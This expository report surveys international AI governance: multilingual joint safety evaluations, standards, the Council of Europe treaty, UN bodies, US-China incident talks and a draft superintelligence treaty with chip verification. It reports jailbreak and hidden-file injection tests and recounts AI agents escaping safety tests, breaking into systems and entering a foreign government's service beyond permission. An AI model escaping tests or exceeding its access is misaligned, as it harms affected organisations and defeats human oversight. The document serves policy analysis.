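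Singapore led the second exercise in the months before the Paris summit. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but some gaps were large. In Japan's own tests, these attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

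Both people and an AI model graded the answers. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people rejected 81. The AI grader accepted 40 of those, often because a harmful answer began with a warning. People therefore accepted 80% of the answers and the AI grader about 90%, which is China's pass mark for chatbots. Korea's four human reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

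The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on two models that attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others hid a malicious instruction in a harmless-looking file. On average, one model behaved safely in 46% of tasks and the other in 23%. These figures partly reflect limited ability, because an agent could also fail by being unable to complete a harmless task. The two AI graders disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They classified one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

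Britain led a separate part on hacking, in which the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two other models on two sets of tasks. They changed one setting at a time and were surprised to find that most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped on the harder tasks. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The number of attempts also mattered. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others, so a tester who ran each task once could easily have got the wrong impression.

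The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the other two. The work was also divided unevenly among the participants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could spot such errors in Kiswahili but did not control the graders.

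### Accepting another country's test

Foreign tests can still be useful despite these problems. After the first three institutes shared their code and logs, the spread in their mathematics scores fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6. A regulator could therefore accept a foreign result if it came with the settings, code and transcripts, and the regulator's own staff could rerun a sample.

Sharing the evidence behind test results is hardest for the most dangerous abilities. Transcripts from a biological-weapons test might help someone build one, and Canada's institute recommends withholding such sensitive material. Regulators would then have to either trust results they could not fully check or share the details only with a few cleared officials.

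Laws differ as well. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers and found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for a violation, because the poem's copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. Two competent graders could therefore agree on what the model wrote but disagree on whether it was a violation. Regulators can avoid this problem by sharing measurements and applying their own law to them.

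### How a technical standard becomes a rule

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee of national standards bodies. The usual process has four stages:

1. A member proposes a standard, and the others vote on whether to start.
2. Experts write drafts and revise them until the committee broadly agrees.
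3. National bodies vote on a nearly finished text. It needs support from two-thirds of the committee's voting members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.
4. ISO and IEC publish the standard, usually about three years after the proposal.

ISO and IEC published their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It specifies how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and review its own work. An auditor can certify a company against it, but it sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

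A standard becomes binding when a contract or a law refers to it. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on suitable international standards where these exist. In the EU, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO/IEC text or write their own. The Commission then assesses the standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and companies that follow it are then presumed compliant. For the AI Act, the European bodies decided to write a separate standard on quality management. The draft reached public consultation in October 2025, 29 months after the Commission's request.

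The top AI score rises by about 42 points in three years at the pace Epoch AI measured. A standard that names a specific benchmark would probably be out of date by publication. Standards bodies therefore do better to specify how to choose and document tests, and to let regulators update the tests.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for developers that October. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about subjects such as risk evaluation, security, incidents and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

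The first 20 reports, published in April 2025, came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies, and a number of much smaller organisations. The OECD concluded that large technology companies generally described more advanced practices, and that few organisations had good tools for tracing AI-generated content. Because the answers are mostly prose, readers can learn that two companies attack their own models to find weaknesses, but can't tell which does it better.

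The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts at the Évian summit the next month, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A company deciding whether to spend staff time on a report could reasonably conclude that governments had lost interest.

### One set of evidence, three authorities

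Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, distinguish two kinds of interoperability. Technical interoperability means that systems can work together, for example by exchanging data. Regulatory interoperability is deliberate overlap between countries' rules, such as two laws that refer to the same standard. Mutual recognition goes further, because one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own. Putting it into practice can take a long time. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement for human medicines was not fully working until July 2019.

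Suppose a developer in Singapore with annual revenue of $800 million has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and wants to offer a chatbot in the EU, California and, through a subsidiary, mainland China. It has a file of English-language tests on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the evidence | AI Office | The public | Provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration |
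| What the developer provides | Full risk report | Summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Test results, question bank and blocked keywords |
| Timing | Before release | At release | Before release, then waits for acceptance |
| Use of the existing file | Most of it | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Little, since it needs Chinese-language and political tests |

Interoperability would let the developer write the chapters on weapons and hacking once, in a format that both the EU and California accepted. With mutual recognition, the AI Office could accept a weapons test that CAISI had run, so the developer would not have to repeat it. Mutual recognition would change less in California, which does not approve models before release. China could share some tests on malware or chemical weapons, but its regulator would still have to judge for itself whether the chatbot's answers about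 Chinese politics were acceptable.

### Do voluntary schemes achieve anything?

Critics can point out that companies and governments give up little. OpenAI could loosen its framework without penalty, and the United States could miss two joint tests without breaking a promise. Voluntary schemes may delay legislation if politicians treat a summit declaration as progress in itself.

The reply is that legislators cannot require a good test until somebody has worked out how to run one. There is some evidence for this. California made safety frameworks compulsory sixteen months after companies promised them in Seoul, and the EU's Code of Practice also calls for them. Under the Code, model tests should also be reproducible and hold up outside test conditions, as NAAIMES notes, and the joint exercises showed that both are difficult to achieve.

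This reply is convincing for test methods and documents, but much less convincing for the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Even California leaves each developer to set its own limits. Neither the summits nor the network has produced a common limit that a legislature could adopt.

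## The Council of Europe treaty and the United Nations process

The Council of Europe has gone further than the summits by writing a treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first treaty to set binding duties on AI, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations, which includes nearly every country, has so far created a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, neither of which can make rules.

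### A treaty of principles

The Council's member governments began considering a legal framework in May 2019, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The governments chose a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets out aims and institutions and leaves most of the detail to national law or later agreements. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) reports three arguments for this choice from the preparatory study: detailed duties might be premature, governments would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid rules could hold back innovation.

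The convention binds the governments that join it, not companies. Each government must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights and does not undermine courts, democratic institutions or public debate (Council of Europe, 2024). It must have measures on privacy, discrimination, transparency and accountability, and a process for managing risks. Where appropriate, that process should require testing before an AI system is first used and again after significant changes. The government must also consider whether to ban uses that it finds incompatible with human rights or democracy.

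If a city's housing office uses an AI system that ranks a disabled man near the bottom of its list of applicants, the convention requires his government to have measures that let him get enough information to contest the decision and let him complain to a competent authority. If he deals with a chatbot, he should normally be able to find out that it isn't a person. The convention does not specify how long the authority has to answer him, or what the city must do if the ranking was wrong.

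National law may already provide most of what the convention requires. The Council of Europe (2024) explains in its commentary that the convention is not intended to create new human rights, and that governments can comply by keeping their existing laws. Even non-binding guidance can count as a compliance measure. A country with good laws on discrimination and data protection could therefore join without passing a new statute. The convention also names no specific technology or compute threshold, which should keep it applicable as the technology changes but would make a violation hard to prove.

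Stoyanova argues that such general duties are not necessarily weaker than the AI Act's detailed ones, because courts can use them to interpret existing human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other Council treaties when deciding cases. If it consults the convention, people could be affected even in Council member countries that never joined it.

### Companies, national security and research

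Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the level of protection fell during the negotiations, partly because the drafters decided to regulate private companies only indirectly. The drafting group met in private, and the official records of the main sessions do not show which governments wanted this.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government must address the risks, either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, contains three such declarations. Norway will apply the duties to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act and other EU law, and Ukraine will take other measures,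 which it has not specified.

If a bank had used AI to refuse the man a loan, he should therefore have the same protection in Norway as he had against the city. In Ukraine, his protection would depend on measures the government has yet to describe. In the EU, some of the protection will start only in December 2027, when the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties take effect.

Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. A government could try to claim the security exemption for software that identifies people at a demonstration. The convention creates no international court or inspectors to check whether the claim was honest.

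Research on AI systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an agent that escaped a test and copied a company's customer records, because privacy is a human right, but probably not one that only used the company's computing power. The exception is still useful, since the AI Act's exemption for research has already led to a dispute over the hacks of July 2026.

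### One ratification in two years

Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen of the signatories are members of the Council, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed individually, because the EU signed for all 27. China, which did not take part in the negotiations, could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

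Signatories express support for the treaty but are not bound by its duties until they ratify it. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe announced that the EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. As of 23 October, no other signatory had ratified it.

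The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council. The EU counts as one of the five, although it represents 27 countries. It does not count towards the three because it is not a member. Four more signatories must therefore ratify. The convention would then take effect after at least three months. If the fifth ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

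The United States signed the treaty under President Biden and is unlikely to ratify it while the Trump administration opposes binding international rules on AI. Ratification might also change less than it seems, because the binding American laws on frontier models are all state laws. The treaty lets a federal country make a reservation for matters that its states control, and its national government then only has to encourage the states to act.

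Once the convention is in force, representatives of the governments that have joined will meet as a Conference of the Parties to follow up on it. Each government must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can interpret the convention, recommend changes and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine a government or order it to change a law. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one slow parliament could delay it for all the others. A government can leave with a little over three months' notice.

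National oversight may be more effective. Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to check that the party complies. The man in the housing example is much more likely to get help from such a body than from a conference in Strasbourg. But many EU countries were late in setting up their authorities for the AI Act, even though the Act had fixed deadlines and penalties.

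### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion between governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and limited them to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The UN General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel assesses the evidence in a yearly report, which governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups discuss at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

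The panel presented its first report in Geneva, where the dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the summary by Tanner and colleagues. The panel also found links between chatbots that flatter users and severe harm to mental health. It counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

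The panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought these would politicise its work. That fear is reasonable, since the country with the most computing power voted against the panel's members. Without recommendations, governments must decide for themselves what to do about the findings, and they disagree about priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first.

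A yearly report will also struggle to keep up with the technology. The panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, their capacity would grow by a factor of three to eight between reports. The panel plans shorter papers in between, on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

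Tanner and colleagues call the dialogue the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. The EU called for an independent scientific basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom.

The meeting's main result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. As a modest first step, Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. Chatham House notes that this could spare companies from repeating expensive certification in each country. It adds that the approach cannot bind the United States or China, and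 expects it to work best among other countries.

The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, unless the General Assembly extends it. Secretary-General António Guterres, who strongly supported both bodies, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor cannot abolish the dialogue, but it could easily become a lower priority.

### Two proposals in September

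On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement that Finland and Norway had led. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it together with the European Commission. The signatories include Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and Spain, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement refers to AI systems that had escaped safety tests and entered real systems without permission, as the American agents did that summer. It makes three requests:

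1. Companies should test their models before release, under a mandatory requirement, and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI reaches agreed levels of ability.

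The first request is already partly law in the EU but would be new in most other countries. The third is meant to address the pacing problem by making the timing of a meeting depend on what models can do rather than on a fixed date. Governments would first have to agree on how to measure those abilities, which the joint tests of 2024 showed to be difficult.

The statement is only a request that governments "consider" the new body. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes the statement as a call for binding international oversight, which is stronger than the wording Stanciuc reports.

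The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the panel's figures, and France is home to Mistral AI. Britain may not oppose the idea. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

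Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, also raised the idea of a treaty, telling the General Assembly on 26 September that a UN framework convention on safeguards for AI was among the possibilities governments should consider. He warned of loss of control over autonomous systems, the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. He asked for rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

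Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake for companies. He also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, similarly asked for a common legal framework. Singapore did not offer a draft for signature, so no country had to accept or refuse its idea.

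After governments adopt a framework convention, the detailed duties can follow quickly or very slowly. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. Binding limits came much sooner after the ozone convention of March 1985. Governments agreed on them in the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which took effect in 1989. Only a few companies made the harmful chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute to sell, and their governments see the technology as a source of power.

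### The divided vote in November

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives these figures, which come from the UN. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported 42 abstentions in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Abstentions do not count towards the majority, so the draft passed either way.

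The draft had 13 points. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and addressed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Kommersant quotes a passage requiring respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which would fit in the Council of Europe's convention. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft.

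The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed there was no consensus.

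Russia replied that the draft would not duplicate existing work. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said supporters wanted a digital future without dictates from certain states and corporations, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. Cuba said developing countries needed a real part in making both the technology and its rules.

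The 57 countries that voted against the draft included Norway, Canada and Australia, which two months earlier had signed the call for UN members to consider a new supervisory body. A vote against the draft therefore did not necessarily mean opposition to international oversight. Not every country that voted in favour was supporting Russia, either. Mexico, for example, voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates that the panel and the dialogue already have.

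Zambia said it abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. This is a serious problem for a forum whose main advantage is that everyone can attend, and it would probably cost little to fix.

The vote was still a step backwards for the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Like Russia's draft, both consisted mostly of general principles. If governments now divide over such a general text, they will find it much harder to agree on who may inspect a laboratory.

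The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Its votes usually resemble the committee's because the same 193 countries sit in both. An Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation and does not bind any government or company.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer. In November 2013 the members of a treaty that restricts conventional weapons such as mines and blinding lasers agreed to hold talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to prepare a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year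 path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

When the talks began, nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017.

The delay comes mainly from the treaty's consensus rule, which lets a single government block a proposal that nearly all the others support. In December 2024, for example, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly to hold more talks on these weapons in New York, and only three voted against. The campaign against landmines met the same obstacle in the 1990s. Canada and other supporters left the consensus forum, negotiated their own treaty and opened it for signature 14 months later.

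| Process | Began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty, outside the consensus forum | October 1996 | Binding treaty opened for signature, December 1997 | 14 months |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | September 2024, with the Global Digital Compact | First report and first meeting, July 2026 | 22 months |
| Council of Europe convention | May 2019 | Binding treaty opened for signature, September 2024 | 5 years 4 months |
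| Autonomous-weapons talks | November 2013 | Decision to start drafting, November 2026 | 13 years |

Thirteen years is probably too pessimistic a forecast for civilian AI. Governments guard their weapons programmes very closely, and both the UN bodies and the Council of Europe avoided that problem by leaving out military uses. But civilian and military uses are hard to separate for frontier models. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's, so a government may see a limit on civilian models as a limit on its armed forces.

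The landmine treaty shows that supporters can go ahead without waiting for every country, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The signatories of the September call could likewise write a treaty among themselves, and it could set conditions for any company that wanted to sell a model in their countries. The treaty would have much less effect on a model that an American or Chinese laboratory was still testing.

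## The US-China incident channel and proposals for a verified limit on development

In 2026 the United States and China began to discuss AI directly and agreed to set up a channel for serious incidents. Some researchers and politicians want a much stronger agreement that limits how far or how fast companies develop AI and lets each country check that the others comply.

### Two statements about one agreement

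When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first talks in September, during trade negotiations in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, so economic officials were in charge rather than specialists in testing models.

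Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House published a fact sheet. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI.

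| | Chinese statement | American fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Warnings | A communication channel for AI incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents |

The White House and Chinese statements agree on the substance. The White House said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's statement kept "artificial". The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble if American officials took "SI" to mean only the most advanced systems. If criminals used an older model to attack a Chinese hospital, Beijing might expect a warning that Washington did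 not think it had to give.

Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. By comparison, California, New York and Illinois all define reportable incidents and give companies a fixed number of hours or days to report them.

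According to the Chinese statement, the two countries' armed forces would also conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

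### Did the November exchange take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the governments still had not announced a date, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list those subjects.

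Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither that account nor Bessent's television remarks the next day mention a session of the AI dialogue or a working channel.

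Whether the promised exchange took place therefore depends on what the governments meant by it. The Korea Times suggested in September that the White House's deadline referred to the Shenzhen summit, in which case the presidents' conversation was the exchange. If the governments meant a meeting of officials who could decide who staffs the channel and what they report, there was no public sign of one by early December.

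Bessent did announce one result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described the pledge as covering "any military decisions" but then as covering only "major" actions. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose a single target by itself. Xinhua's account contains Xi's general remark about human control but no military pledge. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new pledge would extend that agreement if both governments put it in writing.

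BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety but does not specify any guardrails. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account or Bessent's remarks. The article also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

The American rule restricting China's remote use of advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

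### What an incident channel can and cannot do

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California in 2027 and starts probing the control systems of a power company in Guangdong. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American servers. They cannot tell from the traffic whether it is an accident, a crime or the start of a military operation, and their government may prepare to retaliate.

With a working channel, American officials could say that the agent belongs to a private company, send the addresses it is using so that the engineers can block them, and report when the company has shut it down. Chinese officials could ask questions and check the answers against their own logs. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 to clear up this kind of misunderstanding. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to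 tell the Soviet leadership that the aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate.

However, a government can use the channel to report only what it knows. OpenAI took a week after the break-in at Hugging Face to discover that the agents were probably its own, and Anthropic took about three months to find its first intrusion. In the Guangdong case, officials in Washington might truthfully reply that they did not know whose agent it was. Even after the company found out, its report would go to state offices under the three state laws, and someone would have to pass it on to Washington. OpenAI has also said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise in June, so a test can reach a foreign government's systems.

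The recipient also has to believe the message, because a government that had launched a real cyberattack could describe it as a runaway test. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. They could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on a short form with fields for the time, the systems affected, the type of model and whether the developer has regained control.

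An incident channel also needs someone to answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Monthly test messages and joint exercises would cost little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

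The channel might stop an accident from turning into a conflict. But even if it worked perfectly, it would not require companies to test models or delay their release, and it would not give either country the right to inspect laboratories. The proposals that follow are meant to prevent accidents and much worse outcomes.

### Red lines and the pace of development

In September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. It left the choice of limits to governments but gave examples of what to prohibit, including AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission.

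Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026, with less than four weeks to go. The pledge Bessent described overlaps with one of the suggested lines, but it is between only two countries and has no published text. Other ideas, such as the September request that UN members consider a supervisory body, are still proposals.

Unlike a compute threshold, a red line such as a ban on AI that launches nuclear weapons does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper. Red lines are easier to apply to uses than to abilities, because a government can decide who has access to a weapon. A developer can promise never to build a model that can copy itself to other computers, but it may learn that a model can do this only after training it, and current tests cannot reliably rule the ability out. A rule about abilities therefore has to stop development at a warning point some distance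 before the line.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, addresses the pace of development. State lawmakers in the United States have also asked for a pacing agreement between laboratories. An agreement that bound all the main competitors would give OpenAI less reason to use its framework's clause about less careful rivals. In a workable version, each company might agree not to train any model above a certain size for six months, as long as the others did the same and outside auditors confirmed it.

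American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, which is an obstacle to an agreement among laboratories to limit development. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large car manufacturers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. Laboratories would have a much better purpose, but their lawyers would still hesitate. A state can shield an agreement from federal antitrust law if it adopts a clear policy and actively supervises the companies, but a request from legislators is not enough. Congress could grant an exemption or impose the limit itself, as the SAFE AI Act would allow.

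An agreement between American companies would also leave out Chinese ones. Each American company could reasonably ask what it would gain by waiting if Moonshot or DeepSeek did not. Supporters can reply that the American companies are ahead and could pause briefly without losing their lead, but a long pause would need Beijing's cooperation.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most complete proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. They want to prevent the creation of AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work until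 somebody knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

The draft combines limits on training with controls on chips and research:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.
- Developers must declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and accept monitoring.
- Owners must place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, in a declared and monitored facility.
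- Governments must prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's, low enough to stop a company from repeating the training of DeepSeek's V3, a model from 2024. People could keep using existing models that are safe. A hospital, for example, would keep its current software but could not expect a much better replacement.

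A technical body would count chips, inspect facilities and review the limits. Checking the research ban is harder, because a few people can develop a new algorithm in an ordinary office. For this, the draft relies on interviews with researchers, whistleblower protections and intelligence gathering. If a country appears to be breaking the rules, others can ask for an inspection. If it persists, they can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force. These measures could also apply to countries that never joined.

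Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written. They concede that further advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. They also accept that the limits would hold back useful as well as dangerous progress, and that scientists would lose the freedom to do some of their current work. The military provision is also risky, since a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that the agreement is supposed to make less likely.

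### How computing hardware makes a limit checkable

Verification means the ways in which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. An algorithm can be copied in seconds, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in places with a lot of electricity. A system for checking a limit on training could work in these steps:

1. **Count the chips.** Manufacturers record each advanced chip and its buyer. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and a handful of firms supply the necessary memory and machinery.
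2. **Find them.** Owners declare where their chips are, and inspectors compare the declarations with satellite pictures, electricity use and sales records. A chip can also answer a coded message from a nearby server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up.
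3. **Watch how they are used.** Training requires large groups of chips to exchange data constantly, while smaller groups can answer users' questions. Meters on the power supply and the network help to tell the two apart.
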